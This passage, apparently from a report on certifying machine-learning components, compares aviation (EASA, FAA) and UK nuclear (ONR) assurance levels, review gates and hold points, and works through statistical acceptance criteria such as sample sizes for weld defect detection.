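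The severity of a failure determines the design assurance level. The table lists the number of DO-178C objectives for each level and the limits EASA placed on machine learning in 2024.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | DO-178C objectives | Machine learning EASA will accept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | None |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | None |
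| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much higher crew workload | 62 | Supervised learning only |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No limit stated |

The AI level affects which of EASA's objectives apply, and the assurance level affects how demanding they are. Whatever these levels are, every applicant must describe the AI application in full and assess its safety, security and ethics.

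### Why EASA excludes levels A and B

EASA says it made the exclusion because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It is stricter still about unsupervised learning, in which the training data are not labelled with correct answers. Methods for bounding a model's errors on new inputs are even less mature there, so EASA will consider only level D. Similar limits apply to air traffic management software.

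The line between levels B and C matches what researchers have achieved so far. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have shown that machine learning can be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, including one that classifies runway signs, though such a demonstration does not amount to approval. Above level C, standard verification is insufficient.

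Under ARP4754B, aircraft designers routinely develop some parts of a system at a lower level than the severity of the system's failure would suggest. If a hazardous outcome requires two independent parts to fail, for example, the designer may develop both at level C instead of B. EASA's concept paper also rules out any such reduction for items inside a machine-learning component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a model must meet the full rigour of its assigned level even if it is only a small part of a larger system.

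The refusal makes sense for two trained models. Both may have learned from similar images and may miss the same unusual runway, so they are less independent than they look on a diagram. The refusal is harder to defend if it also denies credit for a conventional guard outside the model. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recounts Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 argument that where a component can have only weak assurance, the architecture should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard. If such a guard never lowers the grade, developers have less reason to build one. The concept paper's wording covers only items inside the component, so an applicant with a conventional backup should ask EASA early whether the backup can affect the level assigned to the component as a whole.

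### What Proposed Issue 3 would change

EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds guidance for Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge).

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the draft's opening chapters, describes two further changes that affect grading. Unlike the 2024 issue, the draft includes Level 0. It also introduces a "net safety benefit", which may lower a system's required assurance level by one if AI demonstrably makes an operation safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system's assurance level could drop below a set minimum.

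This would be a change of principle, because certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. It would also be open to abuse, because the developer has to show the benefit before the system has much of a service record, and a developer who is optimistic enough to overstate the benefit may also overlook the failures. It could also create a loophole, since a reduction from B to C would bring a function below EASA's present bar unless EASA applies the exclusion before it grants the reduction.

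Neither EASA's announcement nor the blog post mentions an end to the exclusion of levels A and B. EASA also told Halldale that its draft rules, NPA 2025-07, initially limit how critical an AI system may be. Those rules are not final. Comments closed in March, and in September Ryan found that EASA had not yet published its responses. Applicants should plan for the exclusion to remain.

### Grading three systems under both schemes

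The three systems graded below are for a nuclear plant, and each has a rough equivalent on an aircraft. A maintenance predictor warns engineers that a pump or an engine part is wearing out, while scheduled inspections continue. A fault adviser recommends what operators or pilots should do in an emergency. An automatic trip shuts down the reactor, or cuts the fuel to an engine that is spinning dangerously fast, with a conventional trip as backup. The grades are illustrative, and a real hazard analysis could change them.

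| System | Nuclear: autonomy | Nuclear: consequence | Nuclear: deployment category | EASA: AI level | EASA: design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance predictor | Low (informative) | Low (no impact) | Minimal risk | 1A | D or E |
| Fault adviser | Low (advisory) | High (significant, undetectable) | Constrained safety-critical | 1B | A or B, so excluded |
| Automatic trip with backup | Medium (limited control) | Low (minor, detectable) | Safety-related and bounded | 3B | A or B, so excluded |

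The schemes agree about the maintenance predictor as long as the inspections continue. If the operator cancels them to save money, a missed warning becomes an undetectable failure of something safety depends on, and the grade rises under both schemes even though the model has not changed.

The scales within each scheme give the fault adviser conflicting ratings. Adelard's autonomy table and EASA's AI level both put it near the bottom, because a person makes the decision. The consequence table and the design assurance level put it at or near the top, because bad advice in an emergency could be disastrous and may look sensible. The Collins altitude adviser also recommends an action, but it is only at level D. A system's authority is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless assessors also consider what its advice is about.

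The two schemes differ most on the trip. The nuclear proposal relies mainly on its backup, a conventional system that shuts the reactor down if the AI fails to act. If the AI acts wrongly, everyone notices at once. An assessor might object that no one approves the trip, which would make the function fully autonomous and its risk high. Limited control seems a better description, since the AI can take only one action and that action leads to a safe state. The engine is a harder case, because cutting its fuel at the wrong moment could itself be dangerous. EASA would start from the severity of the engine failure, and if it did not relax its requirements because of the backup, the application would go no further. A supplier hoping to sell similar technology to both industries could find that ONR is willing to discuss it years before EASA is.

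### How grading goes wrong

An "advisory" label is accurate only if operators are willing to reject the advice. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. If a control room follows the fault adviser every time, the adviser effectively controls the plant. The grader should assume that operators will follow wrong advice unless there is evidence that they catch it. One way to get that evidence is to give trained operators a mix of good and bad advice in a simulator, under realistic time pressure, and count how often they act on the bad advice.

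The same caution applies to tools used in the office. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) places HaGen, a language-model tool that drafts hazard scenarios from aviation incident reports, at Level 1A because an expert reviews every output before it enters any document used for certification. That grade is reasonable as long as the review is genuine. An analyst who has to get through 400 scenarios in an afternoon may stop reading them properly, and the grade would then no longer describe how people use the tool.

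A claim that AI has no effect on safety needs proof as well. Adelard requires a tangible argument for non-interference, but its own examples show how easily non-interference can be assumed. Its possible minimal-risk systems include an alarm tool that draws operators' attention to particular alerts and a chat assistant for operators or designers. The alarm tool could leave a serious alert at the bottom of the list. The assistant could give the same bad advice as the fault adviser, and one assessor could place it in the lowest category while another placed it in the highest. To support the claim, a developer would have to trace every route by which the output could reach a safety function, including the shared network, the operator's attention and the design documents. A data link that physically carries information only out of the plant closes the network route, but the output could still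 influence an operator who reads it on a screen.

Developers often need a grade before anyone has done a full hazard analysis, and Adelard acknowledges that a system may be hard to grade until then. A provisional grade is acceptable if the plan includes a point for revisiting it. Otherwise the early guess tends to become permanent, because raising the grade later would mean extra work and delay.

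Splitting a function is the most technical way to lower its grade. Suppose the failure of an AI landing aid would be hazardous, which puts it at level B, above EASA's limit. The developer divides it into two networks that cross-check each other, declares them independent and assigns level C to each. Each network is now within the limit, although the aircraft faces the same danger as before. EASA bans such reductions inside a machine-learning component, but the ban applies only if the reviewer treats the two networks as one component. A developer can avoid that by describing them as separate products or submitting them at different times. The reviewer should therefore grade the complete function by its worst outcome before looking at its parts, and give each part that grade until the developer proves that the parts fail independently.

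## Placing the gates, as aviation and nuclear regulators do

A system's grade affects how many gates it needs, but the project plan must still specify where they go. Reviewers need enough evidence to examine, but they also need to see it before the developer has spent the money and fixed the design. In aviation, the FAA examines samples of software while developers are still writing it, but generally lets them keep working until formal tests begin. In the nuclear industry, ONR can halt a project at almost any stage, even when there is no radioactive material on site.

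### The four aviation software reviews

Aviation's best-known pattern of gates comes from FAA Order 8110.49, which guides the agency's engineers in approving airborne software. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), an edition of the order that is no longer in force, describes four reviews that the industry calls "stages of involvement".

The planning review comes when the developer has finished most of its plans and its standards for requirements, design and code. The developer must already have reviewed these documents, corrected their faults and put them under configuration control, so that nobody can change them without leaving a record. The reviewer judges whether a team that followed the plans would meet every applicable DO-178 objective. The reviewer also checks the safety assessment and the design assurance level, since a mistake in either would make all the later work too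 lax.

The development review takes place once the developer has completed and checked at least half of the requirements, design and code. If the software must sound an alarm below 500 feet, for example, the reviewer can trace that requirement from the aircraft system specification through the software requirements and design to the lines of code, and see whether any link is missing.

For the verification review, at least half of the test and verification data must be complete. The code must be under configuration control, and the developer must have written the test cases and run them, if only informally. The reviewer checks whether the tests will cover every requirement and enough of the program's structure.

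The final certification review examines the exact version that will fly. By then the developer has finished verification and confirmed that its records match the product. The reviewer reads the configuration index, which identifies everything in the build, and a summary of how the project met its plans. The developer should also address all problem reports and action items before the FAA approves the software.

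Reviewers select a representative set of data and judge from it whether all the work so far complies. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because the same people usually produced the rest of the work under the same plans, so a problem in the sample suggests that there are others elsewhere. Even with sampling, a single review can take about three months, because the review leader contacts the developer at least six weeks before a visit and sends a report within six weeks after it.

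These reviews are weaker gates than they look, because the FAA's order set conditions for holding each one but did not forbid developers to keep working before or after it. If a reviewer found that the developer had failed to show compliance with an objective, the developer had to resolve this before approval but could keep writing code in the meantime. The reviews resemble the witness points in a road contract, where the contractor may continue at its own risk.

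### The hard stop before formal tests

The FAA is stricter about tests that count towards certification. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) requires a conformity inspection before each one, to establish that the item being tested matches the developer's design.

Before a laboratory test, an FAA engineer confirms that the software complies with its design and plans. An inspector then checks that the files came from the controlled software library and that the team followed the approved instructions for building and loading them. The inspector also checks that the version numbers in the unit match the records and that the test equipment matches the test plan. Before a flight test, another inspection confirms that the right software version is in the right hardware on the aircraft and that it starts correctly. The developer can't request the aircraft inspection until the software has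 passed the laboratory inspection.

This stop helps ensure that the test evidence applies to the version installed. If a team tests version 12 and installs version 13, even excellent test results are weak evidence about the aircraft. The risk is greater for a neural network, because two versions can have identical code and differ only in their weights.

### How much the regulator looks at

The FAA removed the four reviews from its policy in April 2017 because it wanted more flexibility in conducting software reviews, according to its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017). The revision now in force, Order 8110.49A, took effect on 29 March 2018. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), still listed it as current in June 2026. Under this revision, the FAA sets the scope and number of reviews for each project and may decide to hold none.

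The industry has kept the old pattern anyway. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022), a guide from a company that sells software testing tools, presents the planning review as the first stage of involvement. The pattern is still a sensible way to organise a project, but before scheduling four FAA reviews, a manager should ask the FAA whether it intends to hold them.

The 2018 order includes optional example worksheets for setting the level of FAA involvement. They start from the assurance level, which suggests low involvement at level D and medium or high at levels A and B. An assessor then scores 25 criteria, including the applicant's experience, its service history, the novelty of the design and the ability of its designees, the people the FAA authorises to make checks on its behalf. A higher score, up to a maximum of 212, means less involvement. Any total above 130 gives low involvement at level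 C and medium at level A.

This scoring suits machine learning badly, because novelty accounts for only 10 of the 212 points. An experienced manufacturer proposing its first neural network at level C could get zero on all five criteria that concern the system itself and full marks on the rest. It would lose only 42 points, and its score of 170 would still result in a recommendation of low involvement. Under the 2011 order, if a project raised a question that might need new FAA policy, such as a new technology, involvement was typically high at levels A and B and at least medium at C and D. The worksheets in the 2018 order omit that exception, although the order lists new technology among the factors to consider. An FAA office that uses the worksheets for AI would do well to apply the old exception too.

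EASA's *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement* bases that level on how likely a failure to comply is to go unnoticed and how badly it could affect safety, without adding up points. The criteria are novelty, complexity, severity and the performance of the organisation. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses a similar test, and the table for minor changes and repairs in its *AMC No 1 to 21.B.100(b) Level of involvement (LoI)* limits how much a good reputation can help. Every critical design goes into the table's highest risk class, whoever submits it, so an experienced applicant gets a lower class for a novel design only if the design is not critical.

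The risk class then determines what the regulator does. Under EASA (2024) guidance on flight testing, for example, the agency's crew takes no part at the lowest of four classes, flies a few agreed test points at the next, and flies a large number at the highest. EASA can revise its involvement during a project if problems or unforeseen features emerge, and it may review any compliance data whatever the class. That flexibility is valuable for machine learning, where a late decision to retrain can make a settled design uncertain again.

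### Hold points on British nuclear sites

*Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, describes two kinds of power behind ONR's hold points. One kind, primary powers, comes from the standard conditions of a nuclear site licence. The six primary powers are specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. For instance, ONR can notify a licensee that it must not continue with an activity without ONR's formal consent. Breaching such a hold point is an offence. ONR finds these powers inflexible and often unnecessary, because the licence fixes when and how it may use them.

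Derived powers come from the arrangements that several licence conditions require the licensee to make for controlling construction, modifications, commissioning and decommissioning. The licensee can give ONR a role in these arrangements, for example by stating that no modification in the highest safety category may begin without ONR's agreement. These powers have no basis in statute, and the licensee can update them after consulting ONR.

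Licensees write some of ONR's powers into their own arrangements, but ONR has to be content with those arrangements. If a licensee ignores a derived hold point, or the arrangements prove too weak, ONR can use its primary powers. This approach gives both sides hold points that fit the site and that they can change as the project changes.

A typical hold point works as follows:

1. The licensee categorises the proposed change by its safety significance and suggests where the hold points should be. A site-wide schedule lists the accountable person, the documents due and the target date for each release.
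2. ONR's lead inspector meets the licensee to understand the activity, its hazards, the evidence and the timing.
3. The lead inspector draws up a permissioning plan, which sets out the scope, how ONR will release the hold point and which specialists will advise. The choice depends on factors such as hazard, complexity, novelty, safety margins and how much the safety case relies on people.
4. The licensee's internal reviewers examine the safety case, usually ending with its nuclear safety committee. The licensee submits the case only after the last of them has endorsed it.
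5. ONR's specialists assess a sample of the evidence, chosen according to risk, and may inspect the site to see whether it is ready.
6. ONR records the reasons for its decision, and an independent inspector checks the release document before ONR issues it.

ONR typically advises licensees to allow three months for its part. This is not a deadline, since a large or poor submission can take longer. Licensees are supposed to submit early enough that the project does not have to wait for ONR.

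Internal sign-off comes first because if ONR commented on a draft while the licensee's committee was still considering it, members might defer to the regulator and stop looking for faults themselves. When time is short, ONR may accept a mature draft so its specialists can get familiar with it, but it gives no feedback until the formal version arrives.

The form of the release depends on the stakes, but every method leaves a record of who allowed what. For more significant activities, ONR issues a formal letter called a licence instrument. For lesser ones, an email or the minutes of a properly constituted meeting may be enough, if the licensee's arrangements allow it. ONR can also take a submission for information only. It then tells the licensee that it plans no formal action, and the licensee proceeds under its own arrangements.

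ONR also checks its own decisions, and scrutinizes riskier ones more closely, according to its *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023). In exceptional cases, such as a decision that will temporarily raise risk or attract media coverage, the decision-maker asks other senior inspectors for their views. These inspectors normally have five working days to reply in writing, and they may not confer until everyone has replied, to guard against groupthink. The first AI component in a reactor's safety system would probably attract enough attention to qualify for this review.

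### Stopping work before there is a hazard

ONR may set hold points for pouring a reactor building's concrete, and for installing and testing equipment before any nuclear material arrives. It may do so because this work can rule out safer designs, even though it exposes nobody to radiation.

The ALARP test takes account of cost, and the cost of an improvement can rise sharply as a project goes on. Before construction, a second cable route for a backup system might cost little. Once the walls are up, adding it might mean demolishing part of the building, and the licensee could argue that the improvement is no longer reasonably practicable. The plant would then be less safe than it could have been because the licensee had built too soon. ONR can prevent such arguments by judging the design early.

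Cheap, harmless preparatory work can also limit later options, so ONR may choose to control changes in a low safety category that could do this. It also watches for licensees dividing a project into minor proposals that each look harmless, when the whole project would belong in a higher category. This is similar to splitting an aircraft function to lower its grade.

An AI project can close off options just as early. Suppose a designer plans to detect a reactor fault with a neural network that hasn't been built yet, and leaves no room for a conventional sensor. The decision creates no immediate danger, but if the network later proves impossible to assure, the cheapest remedy, installing a conventional sensor, is no longer available. A review just before switch-on would find the problem when everyone has the strongest reason to explain it away.

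### The process industries' five stages

Chemical plants and refineries use a third pattern. The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, the combinations of sensors, logic and valves that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. It sets out five stages for a functional safety assessment, an independent judgement of whether the system provides the protection it should:

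1. after the hazard analysis, once engineers have specified what the system must do;
2. after the design;
3. after installation and final validation, but before the hazard is present;
4. after a period of operation and maintenance;
5. after a modification, and before decommissioning.

The plant operator organises these assessments and must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team. At the fourth stage, assessors check whether the design's assumptions, such as how often a valve sticks or staff bypass an alarm, have proved true in practice. Aviation's software reviews have no equivalent stage. It is at least as necessary for trained models as for valves, because the models depend heavily on assumptions about the data they will receive.

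The table compares the three patterns. The aviation column describes the reviews as they stood before 2017.

| | Aviation software reviews | Nuclear hold point, primary power | Nuclear hold point, derived power | IEC 61511 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FAA engineer or authorised designee | ONR | ONR, through powers the licensee grants | Team including a senior person from outside the design team |
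| When | After planning, at least halfway through development and through verification, and on the final build | Where the licence conditions allow ONR to intervene | At stages the licensee proposes and ONR accepts | After specification, design, installation, early operation and modification |
| Legal force | Reviews are discretionary, but the product needs approval | Breach is an offence | No statutory force, but ONR can turn to primary powers | A standard that safety regulators treat as good practice |
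| What the reviewer samples | Links from requirements to code and tests, coverage, quality records | Safety case evidence and site readiness, according to risk | The same, or an inspection alone for simpler work | Hazard analysis, design, validation and maintenance records |

Nuclear hold points give the regulator the firmest control over the work, but they delay it by months each time. Aviation reviews let a regulator see more of the work with less delay, but they rely on the developer being willing to act on bad news before it is forced to. A developer under commercial pressure may not be willing, which is an argument for a mandatory stop wherever the next step would be hard to reverse.

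### Early talks and their dangers

Developers of AI components have few precedents to follow, so they gain a lot from talking to the regulator before they submit anything. ONR uses these talks, called touchpoints, to find where a proposal may fall short and to give advice while it is still easy to change, particularly when a licensee plans something novel or hasn't compared enough options. Specialists can visit the site or watch trials, and the different regulators involved can discover early if, for example, a security requirement conflicts with a safety one.

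ONR also warns its inspectors against meeting too early or too often. The licensee may take the absence of objections as acceptance of an immature draft, and its internal reviewers may be less critical of an idea the regulator seems to like. Such meetings also weaken the regulator's independence, because an inspector who has spent a year helping to shape a test plan will find it harder to reject the result. ONR therefore wants each meeting to have a specific outcome agreed in advance. For an AI project, it would also help to record all advice with a note that it is not an approval, and to have someone who did not give the advice assess the submission.

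A regulatory sandbox is a more elaborate touchpoint, in which regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal together before anyone applies for permission. The nuclear sandbox on AI ran from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR led it, joined by the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, the Environment Agency and Britain's general workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The companies were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the testing firm TÜV SÜD also contributed. ONR counted more than 20 participants from ten organisations.

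The participants studied the inspection of welds and the sorting and measuring of nuclear waste. For each use, they began with a two-hour online workshop, continued with half-day sessions to define the problem, and then met in person for a full day. They built fragments of a mock assurance case and discussed four topics:

- what the requirements for the AI component should be;
- how to show that the component meets them;
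- how to monitor it in service and when to validate it again;
- how people would work with it and how far they should trust it.

The companies found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation and reported less uncertainty about their projects. ONR concluded that the discussions were productive because the proposals were real and detailed. It expects that, for now, each application will need its own framework of evidence, so the sandbox did not produce a template that the next developer can fill in. The short timetable limited how many suppliers and outside experts could join.

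The money for the nuclear sandbox came from a government fund of up to £3.6 million, shared among AI projects at several regulators. ONR acknowledges that work on this scale needs dedicated funding. It is considering whether industry could pay for future sandboxes or run its own, and whether a smaller exercise could test an early design for fundamental flaws.

The sandbox also shows how hard it is for a regulator to stay detached. Its stated aims were to accelerate the use of AI and to move the industry gradually towards applications with more autonomy and greater safety significance. Those aims are legitimate for a government innovation programme, but they are in some tension with a regulator's duty to refuse weak applications later. The participants also explored more ambitious options than the companies had originally proposed. ONR's decision to give any real application to a separate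 team deals with much of this problem. That separation would matter even more if industry paid for the next sandbox.

### Five gates for a machine-learning project

Together, these patterns suggest that a gate is most useful just before a step that is hard to reverse or uses up irreplaceable evidence. Regulators did not design any of the patterns for trained models, but a machine-learning project has five such steps. The plan below is illustrative and borrows from all three industries.

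| Gate | Decision | What must exist first | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data frozen | May the final training run begin? | Operational design domain, data requirements, checked labels, test data locked away | Planning and development reviews |
| Model frozen | May this model go into the product? | Fixed weights and settings, training records, results on the locked test data | Verification review |
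| Integration | May formal tests of the whole system begin? | The right model on the real hardware, with its monitor and guard in place | Conformity inspection |
| First live use | May the output affect real operations? | Safety case endorsed by internal reviewers, trained staff, a fallback that works | Nuclear hold point, third IEC 61511 stage |
| Each widening of use | May the system do more, or work with fewer checks? | Results from current use and a safety case for the new use | Fourth and fifth IEC 61511 stages |

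The data gate covers most of what planning and development reviews cover for ordinary software, because the training examples act as the model's specification. Developers usually improve a model by training it, studying its mistakes and collecting more data. A gate that blocked all training until the data were perfect would encourage them to work around it. They should be free to experiment, and the gate should apply to the training run that produces the model they intend to submit.

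Reviewers can sample data much as they sample software records. If a reviewer checks 500 labels at random and finds no errors, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of the labels are wrong. A set of 100,000 images could still contain almost 600 errors. These could all be in one rare but important condition, such as fog, so the reviewer should also sample each such condition separately. This gate is also the last easy opportunity to check whether the design leaves room for a conventional backup.

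Aviation's halfway rule works for data but not for models. A reviewer can learn a good deal from half of a labelled dataset, just as from half of a program, but can learn little about a finished model from a half-trained one, because the two may behave quite differently. Early results are useful for a touchpoint but should not count towards approval.

The model gate exists mainly to protect the test data. Developers must freeze the model before they open the locked data, and they should get very few attempts. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a team tests 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The real figure would be lower because similar models tested on the same data would not be fully independent, but repeated attempts would still make a lucky pass more likely. A team that fails, studies the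 failures and retrains needs new test data, so it should set aside a reserve at the data gate.

At integration, an inspector can follow the FAA's conformity procedure almost line by line. The weights should come from a controlled library, and the team should use approved instructions to convert them for the target hardware. The file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, should match the one in the records. The inspector should check the software that prepares the model's inputs in the same way, because a camera driver that scales images differently can make a good model produce bad output.

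The hazard usually first appears when a system goes into live use, so the most independent party available should decide whether to allow that step. For a nuclear safety function, that party would be ONR, which would give a formal written release. For the cruise-altitude adviser, the FAA's ordinary equipment approval is enough. A maintenance predictor that cannot affect safety may need only a decision by someone in the company who did not build it.

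If ONR had to release all five gates one after another, at three months each, the project would spend 15 months waiting. For most systems, independent assessors within the company can decide at the first three gates, and the regulator can sample their records later. For an AI component with a significant safety role, the regulator needs to be involved earlier, because the design will already be fixed by the fourth gate. A light hold point at the data gate, which ONR can release by email if the licensee's arrangements allow it, would achieve this with little delay.

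The last gate is the easiest to overlook because companies often widen a system's use without changing the model, for example by installing it at a second site or letting it handle a new type of waste. ONR expects a fresh assessment when a model moves to a new application, because its training data may not suit the new setting. Lessons from the first use can speed up the second, but they count for less if people will rely on the model more than before. Removing a human check also widens the system's use, even at the same site with the same model, and a manager who does it to save time may not realise that it needs approval. The release document for first live use should therefore list the checks that the approval depends on, so that removing any of them means the system must pass the gate again.

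## Setting the evidence that opens a gate

Well-placed gates can still let a poor model through if their only criterion is that the model performs "well enough". Reviewers can enforce a criterion only if some possible result would fail it. Before the test begins, they need a written criterion that specifies the quantity to be measured, its limit, the conditions in which the limit applies, the size of the test and the confidence required in the result.

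A target from the British nuclear sandbox shows how easily a criterion can be left ambiguous. One proposal used a camera to judge how runny radioactive sludge is from the way its drops deform. According to ONR, its preliminary objective was to characterise at least two out of every three drops correctly, in sets of three. A model that judges each drop correctly 90% of the time will get at least two right in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%, of sets. If the objective applies to every set, this model fails it about once in 36 sets. If it only requires two-thirds of drops to be correct on average, the model passes easily, as would a much worse one. A reviewer could not have enforced the objective as written, though the developers still had time to clarify it because they had not yet collected any training data.

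### From requirements to the installed model

EASA's framework for this evidence is learning assurance, a set of planned actions meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a model's training. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to the design of each part, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the parts and then the whole. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The W runs down through requirements and data to training, up through verification of the trained model, down again to the software and hardware that will run it, and up through tests of the installed version. Developers can return to earlier steps at any point, and they usually do so during a project.

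The table lists the main evidence due at each step. The last column gives illustrative failures for a model that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images of the runway.

| Step | Evidence due | A result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Required performance, safety and interfaces; a range for each condition in the operational design domain; quality requirements for the data | No lower limit on visibility |
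| Data management | Data sources, labelling rules and checks, a record of every change to the data, three separate data sets, an analysis of coverage | No images with the sun low ahead |
| Training | Model design and settings, training curves, results on the validation data, evidence that training is reproducible | A repeat run gives a much less accurate model |
| Model verification | Results on the test data; tests of each requirement; tests with noisy, rare, out-of-range and deliberately misleading inputs | Ordinary camera noise moves the estimate by 10 metres |
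| Implementation | A record of every conversion and optimisation, and the tolerance for differences | An engineer compressed the weights and left no record |
| Verification of the installed model | Results of the same test data on the target hardware; tests with the real sensors | Outputs differ from the trained model's by more than the tolerance |

Developers use the training data to fit the weights, the validation data to choose between candidate models, and the test data to judge the one they chose. EASA expects applicants to set acceptable levels for accuracy, stability and robustness before training, but it lets them choose the numbers because the right levels depend on the use. The reviewer should therefore challenge the numbers at the data gate, because a reviewer who has accepted a weak limit will have little ground for later refusing a model that meets it.

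Coverage is the hardest item to turn into a number. One method is to divide each operating condition into bands and count the examples in every combination. Ten conditions with five bands each give 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, combinations, far more than most projects could fill. At the end of the process, EASA asks applicants to confirm that they have evaluated performance across all pairs of conditions. Ten conditions make 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, so there are only 1,125 combinations to fill, and a single image counts towards 45 of them. Checking pairs is more practical, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens, so pilots and engineers have to identify the dangerous three-way combinations themselves.

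EASA's research project on the approval of machine learning, MLEAP, found similar limits to these methods. Drawing on that project, EASA states in its guidance that developers must assess data completeness case by case, using several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert work and judgement. A coverage criterion can therefore be partly numerical, but a competent person must also sign it off.

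### Checking that the installed model is the one they tested

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it for smaller hardware. They may remove parts used only in training, change the file format, or store each weight with fewer digits. If a change could affect the model's behaviour, EASA wants the developer to assess it as part of training and verification, before implementation begins. Changes made during implementation must not alter behaviour or performance beyond the stated tolerance.

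The trained and installed models can get the same overall score but behave differently. If each gets 97% of 10,000 test images right, each is wrong on 300. If they are wrong on different images, they disagree on 600, and some of the installed model's new errors might be in the most dangerous conditions. The criterion should therefore limit the difference on each image as well as in overall score.

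The hardware can cause differences too. EASA notes that graphics processors have features, such as complex interference between tasks, that existing aviation guidance doesn't cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check the match after integrating the model into the wider software or system, because checking individual software or hardware items can't confirm it. The integration gate is therefore the earliest point at which engineers can confirm the match.

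### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six measurable characteristics of a trained model. The meanings in the table come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the criteria are examples for the runway model.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A criterion that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Position within 2 metres on 99% of images |
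| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | No position shown when cloud hides the runway |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use | Average error below 1 metre on approaches it has never seen |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is | True position inside the model's stated margin 95% of the time |
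| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | A 5% change in brightness moves the position by less than 0.5 metres |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | At least 30 approaches in every pair of conditions |

Nearly all of these have a counterpart in the W-shaped process. EASA's stability tests measure sensitivity, for example, and its data management step covers completeness. EASA also requires applicants to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the installed model. An applicant could therefore use much of the same evidence for both agencies.

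### Judging the process or the product

The draft joint standard, ED-324, follows the W-shaped development process. It treats the machine-learning component as a single unit, whether the component spans several pieces of software and hardware or is only part of one. The developer defines the component's requirements and structure, manages the data, designs and trains the model, and verifies the results. After that, the existing software and hardware standards apply to the design. The severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and what records the developer must produce. The FAA considers the draft too focused on process.

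The committee defended this approach at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a balance of safeguards that also includes performance limits, system-level requirements and a ban on learning in service. The committee argued that a controlled process limits development errors and unintended behaviour. The draft leaves out information security and human factors, so an applicant that meets every objective still needs separate evidence that attackers can't corrupt the data and that pilots can use the output properly.

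The FAA's preference for measuring the finished model makes sense because that is what flies, but the value of a measurement depends on how the model was developed and tested. A perfect score is worthless as evidence if the test images were also in the training data, and a reviewer can't tell from the score whether they were. The reviewer can find out only from records of where the images came from, who had access to them and when the developer froze the model.

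The weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on how thoroughly the model can be measured. For the Collins altitude adviser, which has a conventional algorithm as a reference, measurements could supply most of the evidence. For a runway camera, data quality and test independence matter more, because measurements cover a much smaller share of the conditions in which the model will operate.

### The weld radiographs, worked through

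The sandbox's weld inspection proposal had a much better criterion than its sludge proposal did. Radiographers now examine X-ray images of welds for defects such as pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, because a bad weld could leak radioactive material. Under the proposal, one AI component would find defects and another would sort them into "acceptable" and "actionable". A radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but only periodically review those the AI had cleared. ONR roughly estimates the benefit at £20 million for a typical new power station.

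The target is a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at a 95% confidence level, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. The smallest test that can meet this target has 29 independent defects, all of which the model must find. A model that detects exactly 90% of defects, and so is only just unacceptable, has a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding all *n* defects in a test. That chance is about 0.052 with 28 defects, which is above the 5% that the confidence level allows, and about 0.047 with 29. A worse model would be even less likely to pass.

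If the model misses one, 29 defects are no longer enough. For a plan that allows one miss, the developer must add the chance of no misses to the chance of exactly one:

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This sum first drops below 0.05 when *n* is 46. Allowing two misses adds a third term, the probability that exactly two defects escape, and raises the required sample to 61.

All three plans protect the plant about equally well, but they treat good models very differently:

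| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance that a 90% model passes | Chance that a 95% model passes | Chance that a 98% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

The smallest test therefore creates more work for most developers than it saves. A model that finds 98% of defects would fail it almost half the time, and the team would then need new test data to try again.

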